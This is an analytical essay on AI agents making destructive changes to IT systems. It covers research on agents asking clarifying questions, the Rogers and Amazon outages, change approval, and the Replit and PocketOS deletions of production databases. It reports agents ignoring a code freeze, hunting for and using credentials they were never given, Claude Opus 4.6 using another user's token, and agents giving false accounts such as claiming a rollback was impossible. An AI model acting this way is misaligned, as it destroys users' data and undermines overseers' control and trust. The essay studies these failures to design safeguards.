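Showing someone a list and asking for a "yes" is a weak check for almost everyone. Most users could not judge a list of 47 cloud resources, and they would soon tire of questions about them. Expertise would not solve this, as Grigorev teaches Terraform and still let the command through. People who see many permission prompts also come to approve them out of habit.

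In the scope check, the agent or the software around it makes the comparison and asks the user a question only when something does not match. The question should be about something the user knows. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026), in *Asking What Matters*, studied which questions users can answer. They had two models write questions about 500 incomplete software bug reports, then checked whether the full report contained the answer. The answerable questions tended to be about things a user can observe, such as the web address in an error message, while the unanswerable ones were often about the program's internal state. Asking more questions often did not improve the results and sometimes made them worse.

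They then trained a small model to ask better questions. Its questions helped a coding agent fix about as many bugs as GPT-5's did, but it asked an average of 3.0 per bug instead of 5.1. The users in this study were simulated and never got tired or misremembered anything, so the results probably overstate how well both models would do with real users. The finding about internal state still applies to deletions. The events manager can tell an agent whether to keep her website, but not whether a state file is current.

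A harder problem is that agents often don't ask at all. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) removed three to five pieces of information from each of 300 programming and database tasks, and gave the models a tool for asking a simulated colleague. Leading models solved 75–89% of the tasks when they had full information, but 4–24% when they had to decide for themselves what to ask. The test is harsh, because a model that fills in three gaps out of four still fails. But the models often missed gaps, and Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes recognised that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway.

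The timing of a question also matters. Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, supplied missing information at different points in a task. On one set of tasks, agents that learned the true goal after 10% of the work succeeded at least once in three attempts 78% of the time, compared with 40% for agents that never learned it. The information no longer helped when it came 70% of the way through. In separate sessions where models could ask at any time, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of them, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. The two that asked waited, on average, until they were 43% and 50% of the way through.

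Many gaps only become visible once the agent has looked around, so it can't ask everything at the start, even if that finding seems to favour doing so. In the database tasks of Trinh and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.6 found 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, and 11% when it had only the written task. For a deletion, both findings support restating the goal at the start, then investigating without changing anything, and asking about any mismatch before the first change. A late question can still save a database if it comes before the deletion, although it may do little for a half-written report.

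Newer models have not solved the problem. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested five models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, with four harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. When the instructions left out the limits on what an agent was allowed to do, the agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, about as many as with full instructions, but stayed within the limits in only 4.7% of runs. Blaming an agent for breaking a rule that nobody told it is partly unfair, but it could have asked what was off limits, and agents rarely did. The events manager's ticket has the same gap, since people who ask for duplicates to be removed seldom think to add that the database must stay.

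How often agents asked depended more on the harness than on the model. Averaged over all the incomplete instructions, agents asked in 26.6% of runs with one harness and in 8.5–10.7% with the other three. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, found a similar effect with an older, smaller model, which asked in 31.8% of runs in one harness and 10.5% in another. Their agents asked more often when it was unclear which object the user meant, but barely more often when a mistake would do more harm. A company therefore can't count on an agent to be more careful with an important database.

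Telling the agent to ask when it is unsure may not help much. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given this instruction either asked about every query or asked questions too vague to be useful. They tested models that answer questions, not agents that run commands, so the result may not carry over fully. Training looks more promising. Trinh and colleagues trained a mid-sized model to ask better questions, and its training on database tasks also helped with programming tasks. *LHAW* (2026) still lists asking only when the answer is worth the interruption as one of the skills that current agents lack.

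The scope check avoids much of this difficulty because the agent does not have to notice that it is uncertain. As with the backup rule, ordinary software can enforce the check by comparing 12 with 47 or finding a database in a list that should contain only servers.

It works less well when the user has no expectation to compare with. Someone who asks an agent to free up space on a full laptop does not know how many files it should delete. The agent would have to look first and propose a limit the user can understand, such as temporary files and old installers but no documents or photos. Once the user agrees, the agent can compare the dry run with that limit and stop if the run includes even one photo.

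## Rogers, 2022, and Amazon, 2025: who approves a change

A scope check can show what a change will touch, but someone still has to decide how much scrutiny the change needs and who should approve it. In July 2022, the Canadian telecoms company Rogers relied on an algorithm to decide how much scrutiny a network change needed. The algorithm rated the change low-risk, so staff could skip laboratory tests and higher approvals, and the change took down phone and Internet service for more than 12 million customers. In December 2025, according to the *Financial Times*, Amazon engineers let an AI agent alter a live system without a second person's approval. Amazon disputes much of that account.

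### Rogers: phase six of seven

Rogers' mobile and fixed-line services shared one core network, a group of central routers that directed traffic between customers, Rogers' own systems and the rest of the Internet. In the weeks before the outage, Rogers was upgrading this core in seven phases. Xona Partners' *Assessment of Rogers Networks for Resiliency and Reliability* (2024), an independent review for Canada's telecoms regulator, traces the failure to the sixth phase.

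Routers send each other routes to the addresses they can reach. Rogers' distribution routers, which sit between the core and the parts of the network nearer to customers, held routes for the whole Internet, and a filter kept them from sending all of these to the core. At 4:43 on the morning of 8 July, staff deleted the filter to clean up the configuration. The distribution routers' standard settings then let all the routes through. Rogers had not set a limit, as it could have, on how many routes a core router would accept. The core began to fail within two minutes, and by 4:58 the routes had exceeded the core routers' memory.

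Mobile phones, landlines, home Internet and some electronic payments stopped working, and many customers could not call 911. Rogers restored service gradually until 7:00 the next morning, about 26 hours after the outage began.

Rogers took about 14 hours just to find the cause. Its engineers normally reached the routers through a management network, but that network ran over the core that had failed, so they could not read the error logs. Many of them also had Rogers phones. The company had to send technicians to its sites, along with SIM cards from its competitors so that they could talk to each other. At 6:00, Rogers' technology chief was warning his counterparts at Bell and TELUS about possible cyberattacks.

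Staff had also made several changes during the same maintenance window, so it was hard to tell which one to undo. They suspected two changes, one of which the records listed as "Completed – No Issues". At first they concentrated on the core routers, where the symptoms were, rather than the distribution routers causing them.

### How the risk rating fell

Rogers had rated the first change in the series "High", later ones "Medium", and the one that deleted the filter "Low", because its algorithm lowered the rating when earlier changes succeeded. Xona Partners says industry practice is to treat such a routing change as high-risk and test it in a laboratory first. A higher rating might not have been enough to catch the error, since Rogers' audit of the configuration also missed it. But a realistic laboratory test would have had a good chance of showing the flood.

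The algorithm's logic has a basis, since five phases without trouble are some evidence that the team was competent and had planned the upgrade well. But the phases were five different changes, and none of them showed what the routers would do without that filter. Even if the phases had been alike, five is a small number. A procedure that fails one time in eight will succeed five times in a row about half the time.

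Risk also depends on how much damage a failure would do, which past success doesn't indicate. The first five phases had gone smoothly, but the sixth affected the core that every Rogers service depended on.

Rogers has since replaced the algorithm. The new one would classify the deletion as a restricted type of change and rate it "High", which brings stricter audits and approvals. A laboratory test can lower the rating, which makes more sense than counting earlier successes because the test covers the change itself. Xona Partners still cautions that the new algorithm is complex and that only use will show how well it works.

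### Agents that rate their own risk

When a troubleshooting agent proposes its first edit to a file server's permissions, its record of successfully reconnecting 500 shared drives should count for almost nothing. The same is true within a single ticket. If an agent has run 20 commands that only read logs, that is no evidence that a 21st command, which deletes something, is safe.

Letting the agent's rating determine whether anyone checks its work is also a problem. An agent that misunderstands a change will probably underrate the risk as a result, and the low rating then removes the reviewer who might have noticed the mistake. At DataTalks.Club, Claude Code described the command that deleted the course platform as "cleaner and simpler". Ji and colleagues found that agents barely asked more often when a mistake would do more harm, which is another reason not to rely on their sense of the stakes.

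Separate software could set the rating from facts about the change, such as which system it affects, how many people depend on that system, and whether anyone has tested a way to reverse it. The agent could raise the rating but not lower it. Setting the rating this way is hard because small edits can have large effects. Software that rated changes by length would have given the deletion of Rogers' filter a low rating. The software would need a list of sensitive things, including routing filters, login systems and backups, and someone would have to keep that list up to date.

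The Rogers outage also suggests two precautions for an agent that works over the network it is repairing. The first is automatic rollback, in which a router returns to its earlier settings unless the engineer confirms the change within a set time. If the change cuts the engineer off, no confirmation arrives and the router reverts. Rogers had not set this up, and Xona Partners is unsure whether it would have helped on the distribution routers. It would still protect an agent from the simpler accident of disconnecting the machine it is working on. The second is to make one change at a time and check the result before making the next, so that if something breaks, there is only one change to undo.

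### Amazon: a bad decision or a bad permission

AWS Cost Explorer shows Amazon's cloud customers what they are spending. In mid-December 2025, it stopped working in one of the company's two mainland China regions.

Two months later the *Financial Times* published an account from four people familiar with the matter. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* covers both that account and Amazon's reply. The four people said the interruption lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own programming agent, make certain changes. Kiro decided it was best to "delete and recreate the environment". Employees also described a second outage involving another AI tool, Amazon Q Developer, and one senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable". The newspaper reported that AWS treated these tools as extensions of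 the engineers using them and gave them the same permissions. The engineers did not need a second person's approval in either case, though AWS would normally require it.

Amazon blames "user error" in the form of a misconfigured role (the set of permissions attached to an account). It says that any other tool, or a person typing commands, could have caused the same problem. It also calls the event extremely limited, since it affected one service in one of 39 regions and prompted no customer inquiries. Amazon told the *Financial Times* that the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default, though users can change this setting. After the incident, Amazon added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production.

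Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is "entirely false". According to The Decoder, Amazon had also said that the second incident did not affect a "customer facing AWS service", a narrower denial. Both statements could be true if something failed inside Amazon that customers never saw.

AI Incident Database's *Incident 1442* (2026) records both accounts of the December interruption without endorsing either. In its statement, Amazon called the interruption brief but didn't say how long it lasted or what Kiro did, so the reports of a 13-hour interruption and a deletion come only from the newspaper's unnamed sources. The two explanations could both be true. Somebody gave an engineer too much access, and an agent working with that access may then have made a poor choice. Amazon is right that a person could have done the same thing, though it isn't clear that a person would have.

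On either account, an agent that inherits an engineer's permissions also inherits any mistakes in them. Engineers often have access left over from an old project or a hasty setup, which does little harm while nobody uses it. But an agent looking for a way to fix a fault may try anything the system allows. Before giving an agent an engineer's role, a company would need to check everything the role permits, which is much more work than checking what the engineer usually does. Giving the agent its own, narrower role is generally easier.

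Inherited permissions also weaken the rule that a second person must approve a change. An engineer who asks for a repair and then approves the agent's proposal can appear to satisfy the rule, but that engineer wanted the repair from the start and may know only what is in the agent's summary. It makes more sense to count the engineer and the agent as one author and have somebody else approve the change.

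An agent can also contribute to an outage without having any permissions. In March 2026, Fortune reported on outages on Amazon's retail site. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI tools, and that it happened because an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an agent had "inferred from an outdated internal wiki" (Fortune, 2026). The company denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers who work with AI tools. If Amazon's explanation is correct, a second approver would have helped only if they knew the wiki was out of date or checked something other than the wiki.

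### The evidence against approval boards

Rogers and Amazon both make more approval look attractive. The best-known evidence against it comes from DORA, a research programme on how organisations build and run software, now part of Google Cloud. DORA's *Accelerate State of DevOps* (2019) surveyed almost 1,000 people who work in or near technology. It sorted them into four groups, from "low" to "elite" performers, using four measures:

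- how often their organisation releases changes
- how long a finished change takes to reach production
- how long it takes to restore service after a failure
- what share of changes cause a failure that someone has to fix

Elite performers typically released several times a day, and at most 15% of their changes failed. Low performers released between once a month and once every six months, and 46–60% of their changes failed. Respondents whose organisations required an outside body, such as a change advisory board or a senior manager, to approve significant changes were 2.6 times more likely to be low performers. DORA found no evidence that formal approval was associated with a lower failure rate. Its explanation is that slow approval leads people to release their work in larger batches, which are more likely to go wrong. Respondents who clearly understood their approval process, whatever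 it was, were 1.8 times more likely to be elite performers.

The 2.6 figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Two of the four measures are about speed, and waiting for a board takes time, so organisations with boards would score worse even if the boards did no other harm. DORA also surveyed people at a single point in time, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. It observes that organisations often respond to failed releases by adding approvals, so some may have boards because they were already performing badly. DORA recruited respondents through mailing lists, social media and word of mouth, and says its sample is probably limited to teams that already know about the methods it studies.

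The finding that organisations with boards did not report fewer failures is harder to dismiss, because preventing failures is the purpose of a board. In separate research, Forrester's *The New Change Management* similarly found that effective change management was associated with better availability, but sending every change to a board was not.

People who run telephone networks or payment systems could reply that a failure rate counts every failed change alike. A change that breaks a shop's search page for ten minutes counts the same as the one that caused the Rogers outage. DORA found that high performance was possible in regulated industries such as finance and government, but that doesn't show whether approval boards prevent rare disasters. A survey of 1,000 people, only about 3% of whom worked in telecoms, would be unlikely to detect such an effect.

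A board would probably have done little for Rogers, though, if it had only seen a request to tidy up some router settings.

Rogers already had a stricter process, with laboratory tests and higher approvals, but the change skipped it because it was rated low risk. Xona Partners recommends audits by several teams, including engineering and operations, and by the equipment makers for critical systems. The reviewers would then be people who know the routers, rather than a committee that reads every request. DORA's current guidance also warns against treating all changes equally and recommends flagging high-risk ones early for extra scrutiny.

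DORA and Xona Partners still differ on who should review a risky change. DORA prefers colleagues of the person who wrote it, while Xona Partners wants other teams involved. Xona Partners seems right about core networks. Rogers' distribution and core routers came from different manufacturers, and a change to one kind brought down the other. A reviewer who knew only the first kind could easily miss that risk.

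A board is even less suited to approving agents' changes than people's. If an agent proposed 40 changes every working day, a board that met for two hours a week would have 36 seconds to review each one.

### Peer review, tests and staged rollout

DORA recommends peer review, in which a colleague approves each change before it takes effect and the system records who approved it. Automated tests then check for faults that people tend to miss. Software can also impose limits that no reviewer can waive. DORA's example is a check that blocks any change that would raise computing or storage costs above a threshold. For a troubleshooting agent, the check could limit how many machines or accounts one change may affect.

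A staged rollout applies a change to a small group of machines first, then to larger groups, with a pause after each to look for problems. Suppose an agent has to update 2,000 laptops, and the update breaks one in 50. If the agent updates them all at once, about 40 employees lose their laptops. If it starts with 20, the chance that any of them breaks is only about one in three, so a first stage without failures is weak evidence that the update is safe. A second stage of 200 will almost certainly reveal the fault, while breaking only about four laptops.

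This works only if a failure in the first group stays there. In Rogers' timeline, the whole core began failing within two minutes of a change to a single distribution router. Updating the routers one by one would not have contained the damage, because they all fed the same core. The first group also has to resemble the rest, and the 30 sites in Atlassian's trial did not.

### Emergency changes and the outages of November 2026

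These checks take time, and sometimes waiting is dangerous. If attackers are already using a flaw in a company's software, they could get in on any day the company spends testing the patch that fixes it. An emergency change fixes the flaw sooner but accepts a higher risk of breaking something.

AI has made this choice much more common by finding flaws faster. The Straits Times' *Surge in software patches likely behind recent tech outages, experts say* (2026) reports that Microsoft addressed more than 1,200 vulnerabilities in November 2026, nearly 20 times as many as a year earlier. *'A failure of implementation'* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Bank of America had hired 1,000 contractors, in addition to 3,000 of its own staff, to patch flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model.

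That month a series of outages hit airlines, banks, technology companies and government agencies in the United States. A spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner told Forlini that botched patches were linked to the bank outages and to the failure of an internal network at the National Security Agency (NSA). The director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, also pointed to patching on a "much larger scale" than before, but said there was no indication that the outages were related.

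Other explanations fit this account less well. Deutscher (2026), in *Recent spate of outages attributed to technical issues*, reports that Microsoft blamed two software bugs for an email outage of nearly a day, and that a router problem in Arkansas led to more than 12,000 flight cancellations. Crosscheck (2026), in *Did Bank CEOs and the NSA Tell Congress AI Patches Caused the Outages?*, argues that the official explanations from the aviation regulator, JPMorgan and the NSA contradict the anonymous sources who blamed patches. Hurried patching is therefore a plausible cause of some of the outages but an unlikely cause of others. AI's reported role was finding the flaws, and none of these accounts attributes an outage to an AI agent.

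The experts Forlini interviewed disagreed about whether the patching had gone wrong. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, called it a failure of implementation, because the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch will affect. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance considered the disruption a necessary phase. He compared it to closing a bridge to repair a crack, which is inconvenient but better than letting the bridge collapse. Both could be right, since an urgent repair can still go badly. Shah's complaint is fairly easy to address, because an agent that proposes a patch could list the systems that depend on the software, so the approver knows what might break.

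Not every flaw is an emergency. The security company VulnCheck, cited in The Straits Times, counted 100,000 publicly disclosed vulnerabilities in 2026, of which attackers were known to have used 1,363, or about 1.4%. The true number is probably higher, and attackers may later use a flaw that nobody is using today. But an organisation that treats every flaw as an emergency in effect has no normal process. DORA suggests making the normal process fast enough to handle emergencies too.

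An emergency can justify shortening the approval and the testing, but seldom skipping the rollback plan. Saving the old version takes little time, and patching a few machines an hour before the rest can still catch the worst faults. A person, not the agent, should declare the emergency. If an agent could declare one, it could shorten its own approval process, which is the same weakness as letting it lower its own risk rating.

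### Which agent actions could be standard changes

The best candidates for standard, pre-approved changes are narrow repairs that affect one user and that the agent can reverse.

| Action by the agent | Standard change? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Reconnect a shared drive on one laptop | Yes | It can restore the old shortcut |
| Restart a stuck print service | Yes, with a limit on repeats | Repeated restarts can hide a fault |
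| Install a tested patch on office laptops | Yes, in stages | It can remove the patch if the first group has trouble |
| Rebuild a test environment | Yes, if software confirms that it is a test environment | A mistake about which environment it is could take down production |
| Give someone access to a folder | No | Someone has to decide whether that person is entitled to it |
| Change a routing filter | No | One mistake can disconnect everyone |
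| Delete and recreate part of production | No | The data and settings may not come back |

Even for an action on the "yes" list, a person would approve each run at first, and the organisation would record the results. If an agent completes 300 comparable runs of the same procedure without a failure, the true failure rate is probably below 1%. That is good enough for repairing a drive shortcut, where a failure usually means another call to the help desk. Someone should check with a sample of the users that the repair worked.

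The owner of the affected system should then grant the approval, for that procedure only. Software should enforce the approval's limits, because an agent may ignore instructions, as one at Replit did during a change freeze, a period in which no alterations are allowed. The approval should lapse after a failure, or when the agent's model, its tools or the system it works on changes significantly. A new model, for example, would not have been tested in those 300 runs. To avoid starting from zero after every update, an organisation could replay old tickets on test machines and then supervise a smaller number of real repairs.

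An agent can't realistically build a comparable record for a change like the one at Rogers. A 1% chance of disconnecting 12 million people is far too high, and showing that the chance was below one in 10,000 would take about 30,000 successful runs. An agent could still help by preparing the change and testing it in a laboratory, but people who know the network should decide whether to make it.

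## Replit, 2025, and PocketOS, 2026: agents that did not stop

Approval rules only work if an agent stops when it lacks approval. In July 2025, an agent on the programming platform Replit deleted a customer's production database after he had repeatedly told it not to change anything. In April 2026, an agent at the software company PocketOS had a credential problem, found an access token that nobody had given it for the task, and used it to delete the company's production data. The Replit customer and PocketOS both got their data back, although the Replit agent had said recovery was impossible.

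### Replit: eleven warnings in capital letters

Jason Lemkin runs SaaStr, a community for people in the business software industry. In July 2025 he was trying to build a commercial app without a developer by describing what he wanted to Replit's agent. By SaaStr's account, the agent deleted the app's production database after nine days of work. The database held 1,206 records on executives and at least 1,196 on companies.

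Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin had declared a "code and action freeze" before the deletion. SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters, but the agent kept changing code. The agent could also reach the live data, because Replit apps then used one database for both testing and customers, while SaaStr had assumed there were two.

At first the agent reported the loss as if it had just discovered it. It wrote that the database "appears empty" and that something must have cleared it since Lemkin last logged in. 80 Level's *AI Coding Tool Deletes Months of Work for Developer* quotes this message and a later one, in which the agent wrote that it had run `npm run db:push` without permission because it "panicked". In many web projects, that command changes a database's tables to match the code, which can delete data. A filter that looked for words like "delete" would probably have let it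 through, because its name doesn't suggest a deletion.

The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback would not work because it had "destroyed all database versions". He seems to have believed this at first, but the rollback worked. The Stack points out that Replit's quick-start guide already described a rollback that covered database changes. SaaStr says the agent had no access to Replit's documentation. If so, it had no basis for a confident answer. A careful technician would have checked the manual or called Replit before telling a customer that his data was gone.

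### A freeze in a prompt and a freeze in the system

A retailer might freeze changes to its IT systems in the week before Christmas. It tells staff not to make changes, and software often enforces the freeze by refusing new releases until it ends. Anyone who needs an exception has to get it from a named person.

Lemkin's freeze was only an instruction. His warnings were just one part of the text the model worked from, and no software checked the model's commands against those warnings before running them. Giving eleven warnings instead of one may have made the model more likely to comply, but it could still run the command.

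To enforce the freeze, Replit would have had to block new releases and give the agent read-only access to the code and the database until Lemkin lifted the freeze. SaaStr says this was impossible with Replit's architecture. Lemkin could not safely ask questions during the freeze, because the agent that answered them could also edit the app.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, replied publicly on 20 July that the deletion was "Unacceptable and should never be possible". He promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem, as NDTV reports. Replit began to separate development databases from production ones. Digital Watch's *Replit revamps data architecture following live database deletion* says this separation became standard for new apps. The company also gave the agent access to its documentation, improved its restore feature and started work on a mode in which the agent could plan but not change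 anything.

SaaStr welcomed the changes but doubted that a planning mode would enforce a freeze. The doubt seems right, since a freeze has to bind everyone until it ends and a user can leave planning mode at any time.

Separating the databases gives stronger protection. According to Replit's *Development and production databases*, the agent can now read production data through a read-only copy but cannot change it, however it interprets its instructions. But if the agent removes a column from the development database, publishing the app removes that column from production too. Replit flags changes that could delete data, lets the user test them on a copy, and applies them only after the user approves. Many Replit users are not programmers, however, and some may not know whether a column is safe to remove. Replit also warns that some older apps may still use one database for both development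 and production.

### PocketOS: one request on a Friday afternoon

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, by its founder Jer Crane, indicates that the deletion happened on the afternoon of Friday, 24 April 2026, although many reports give other dates.

PocketOS was using Cursor, a programming tool, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. The agent was doing a routine task in staging when it found a credential mismatch, meaning that a password or key was not what the system expected. It decided to fix this by deleting a volume, a virtual disk at the company's cloud provider, Railway. It then searched for a token that would let it do so and found one in a file unrelated to its task. Crane had created that token to add and remove web addresses for PocketOS's services and did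 not know that it allowed anything else.

The agent sent a single request to Railway's API containing the token and the volume's ID. Railway deleted the volume, which held the production database, without asking for confirmation. This also deleted the backups that Crane could see, as Railway's documentation warned it would. Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. The newest backup he could restore was three months old.

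On Saturday morning, people arrived to collect rental cars from companies that had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping those companies rebuild their reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. Some of PocketOS's newer customers were no longer in its database, but its payment system kept billing them.

More than 30 hours after the deletion, Railway still could not tell Crane whether it could recover the data. On 27 April he posted that Railway had recovered it, as reported in Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway's reply, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says the customer got all its data back. Railway keeps extra copies at another site in case a data centre fails, and the old API route had only made the backups look unavailable. Some records of the incident omit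 the recovery, including OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, an AI-generated entry in an incident database that mentions significant data loss.

### Borrowed credentials

Suppose the technician repairing the employee's shared drive gets an "access denied" message from the file server. In an old script on the same machine, she sees a colleague's administrator password. Using it might fix the drive in a minute. The rule is to stop, record the refusal and ask whoever runs the server, who can either give her access or do that step for her. She uses only credentials issued to her for this job.

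One reason is that the refusal may be deliberate. The employee might have changed departments that morning and lost her right to the folder. Another is that the technician doesn't know how much access a borrowed password gives, just as Crane did not know that his token could delete a database. The server's log will also record everything she does under her colleague's name, which will confuse anyone who later investigates.

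A token can work without anyone having approved its use for this task. The rule also covers searching for credentials. A technician who comes across a password by accident has done nothing wrong, but a technician who goes through other people's files to find a password has overstepped even before using it.

A technician who follows the rule and asks on a Friday afternoon may not get an answer until Monday. That delay does little harm to a staging task but much more during an outage, so many organisations keep an emergency account that sets off an alarm whenever anyone uses it.

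### Why an agent might break the rule

Before PocketOS lost its data, Anthropic had seen Claude Opus 4.6 use credentials it had not been given. The model's system card, a report on its testing and risks, described several cases from internal use in February 2026. In one, an employee asked the model to submit a code change on GitHub, but it was not logged in. Instead of asking the employee to log in, it searched for an access token, found another user's, and used it despite being aware whose it was. In another, it found a token for the messaging service Slack and posted in a public channel from its user's account.

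These cases show that agents sometimes did not stop, but not why. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes two explanations that fit PocketOS. An overeager agent understands the goal but takes more initiative than the user would approve. In one of Anthropic's examples, an agent met a login error and began searching settings files for other tokens. An agent may instead make an honest mistake about what an action will affect, for example by treating a shared resource as one used only for testing. The PocketOS agent's search for a token looks like overeagerness. The agent may also have mistaken a production volume for a staging one, though the only direct evidence for that is its own explanation.

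The deeper causes are conjecture. Training that rewards finished tasks may teach a model to treat a refusal as an obstacle. Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6 are consistent with this. Given impossible tasks on a simulated computer, the model often used workarounds and, unlike earlier models, did so even when its instructions discouraged them.

Another possibility is that the agent used a remedy common on test systems. Some database software stores its password on the disk when the database is first created, so developers who run into a password mismatch on a test machine often wipe the disk and start again, which is quick and harmless if it holds only test data. Nothing in Crane's account confirms that the agent was following this habit, but it would explain why the agent might delete a disk to fix a password problem.

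Abdelwahab's broader explanation is that agents often fail to distinguish production from staging, and tend to carry on after a mistake when a person would stop and ask for help. Railway has some interest in blaming agents in general, and Anthropic's results are more mixed. In a test of over 100 realistic programming scenarios, including some about deleting data volumes, Opus 4.6 was more consistently cautious than its predecessor. But a model can improve on average and still occasionally make a terrible decision, and a single such decision was enough to cause the damage at PocketOS.

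It makes sense to enforce the rule outside the model, as with backups and scope checks. A company can keep tokens out of every folder the agent can read, and the software that runs the agent can pause it after a login error until a person responds.

### What Railway changed

Before April 2026, a customer who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but a deletion through the API took effect at once. Railway knew about this difference before the PocketOS deletion. On 13 April, eleven days earlier, a customer wrote on its support forum that he had deleted the wrong one of two volumes while repairing a database. The thread, antjanlaban's *Postgress volume lost* (2026), concerns the same API command. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent and that the 48-hour window covered only the website.

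After the PocketOS deletion, Railway extended the window to the API, as its *Changelog #0288* announced. It also began to delay the deletion of a volume's backups, which is probably its most valuable change because it protects against deletion commands from both people and agents, whatever their reason for sending them.

Soft delete still has limits. With a 48-hour window, a volume deleted at four on a Friday afternoon is gone by four on Sunday, possibly before anyone returns to work. That window would have been enough for Crane, who noticed within minutes, but Replit's seven days for a removed production database would cover a weekend. The service also stays down until somebody restores the volume. And soft delete of a volume does not protect data that an agent erases inside a database on a volume that stays in place, which is closer to what happened to Lemkin.

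Crane also complained that every Railway token effectively gave full access. Abdelwahab replied that Railway offered narrower tokens, including ones limited to a single project or to one environment, such as staging. Crane's token covered his whole account. Railway accepted that its setup process made this the easiest choice and promised to make the options clearer.

The narrower tokens would only partly have solved the problem. As Abdelwahab describes them, they limit where a token works but not what it can do there. Crane needed his token to manage web addresses, presumably including those of the live service. A token limited to production could have done that and still deleted the production volume. Crane's proposal to limit tokens by action as well would have protected him better. Abdelwahab mentions finer permissions only for outside apps that a user connects to Railway.

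Railway also recommends staged changes, which existed before the incident. When a customer changes a project, Railway collects the changes, shows how they would alter the system, and applies them only when the customer confirms. This is a good form of dry run, but the PocketOS agent bypassed it by calling the API directly. Railway therefore wants agents to use its dedicated connection, which leaves no token on the disk. The user logs in through a browser and chooses which projects the agent may reach.

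A fixed set of tools can include a dangerous one, so Abdelwahab's claim that the connection's fixed set makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue" is too strong. Another forum post, johanstivenrengifo's *Volume Removal By Integrated AI Agent*, reports that Railway's own built-in agent deleted a database and its disk when the customer had asked it to analyse a connection error. This is one customer's account, and Railway did not reply in the thread. Abdelwahab says the built-in agent holds all destructive operations for the user to review. If the customer is right, that safeguard failed or was not yet in place, and the agent did not need a borrowed token to delete the data.

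### Model, coding tool, cloud provider or customer

There was little dispute over fault at Replit. The company supplied both the agent and the platform, and Masad accepted that the deletion should not have been possible. Four parties had a part in the PocketOS deletion, and they did not all agree on who was at fault.

Crane blames Cursor and Railway. He says Cursor advertises guardrails that can stop commands from damaging production, yet the agent's request went through. He also cites a December 2025 case in which an agent carried on after a user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and a Cursor employee acknowledged a critical bug. He left the question of whether Anthropic's model was also responsible for a later article. When Tom's Hardware reported the recovery, it had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic.

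Railway's defence is that the request carried a valid token, so the API treated it like a request from any other program. That explains the API's behaviour but does little to justify its design, because Railway had already decided that people using its website needed 48 hours to change their minds, and people make mistakes through an API too.

Freedom of the Press Foundation attributes the loss partly to a decision to give an AI agent access to production. Crane would probably object that he gave the agent a staging task and did not know what the token could do. But PocketOS left the token where the agent could read it, and its newest usable backup outside Railway's control was three months old. The warning about backups was in Railway's documentation, though Crane had reason to call it buried.

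Any of the four could have prevented the loss. The model could have asked first, Cursor could have paused the request, Railway could have delayed the deletion, and PocketOS could have kept a recent backup elsewhere. The model made the worst decision that afternoon, but Railway seems most responsible for that decision becoming an emergency, because it had already built the safeguard for one route and a customer had just shown it why the other route needed one. PocketOS shares responsibility for the missing backup. The rental companies suffered most on Saturday, though they had no say in these decisions.

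### What an agent's explanation is worth

Both agents wrote dramatic accounts of what they had done. Replit's agent called the deletion a "catastrophic failure on my part" and rated the damage 95 out of 100, on what Tom's Hardware calls a data catastrophe scale, when Lemkin asked for a score. Crane published the PocketOS agent's answer as a "confession" and treated it as proof that the agent knew its rules and broke them.

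Some of these statements are easy to check, and others are impossible to check.

| What the agent wrote | How to check it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Replit: a rollback will not work | Try the rollback | False |
| Replit: I ran `npm run db:push` | Read the log of its commands | Plausible, since Replit confirmed a deletion |
| Replit: I panicked | No reliable way | Unknown |
| PocketOS: you never asked me to delete anything | Read the conversation | True by the customer's account |
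| PocketOS: I broke the rule on destructive commands | Read the rule | Doubtful, since the quoted rule covers only git commands |
| PocketOS: I guessed that the deletion would affect only staging | Read what it wrote before the deletion, if anyone saved it | Unknown |

Git is a program for managing versions of code, and the request to Railway did not involve it. The agent broke the spirit of that rule, but its claim to have "violated every principle" is broader than the rule it quotes. The version of the confession that Crane published also omits the borrowed token. Someone who relied on it would conclude that the agent should have read Railway's documentation more carefully, and might never learn that the agent had searched for a credential.

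Replit's agent has a similar problem. If the database really looked empty before the agent ran its command, either the agent had checked it incorrectly or something else had already removed the data. The agent's explanation, "I panicked," doesn't establish which happened, and the difference matters to anyone trying to prevent a repeat.

An agent writes this kind of explanation afterwards from the text of the conversation, including the upset user's questions. In *Do not yell at the language model*, Goedecke infers from Lemkin's posts that Lemkin kept pressing the agent until it admitted to making things up. Under that pressure, a model may well produce an apology whether or not its details are right. Goedecke also argues that an admission of incompetence in the conversation makes further mistakes more likely. He offers no experiment to support this, but it is a reason to begin a recovery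 in a new session with the logs, which takes little effort, instead of asking the same agent to repair its own damage.

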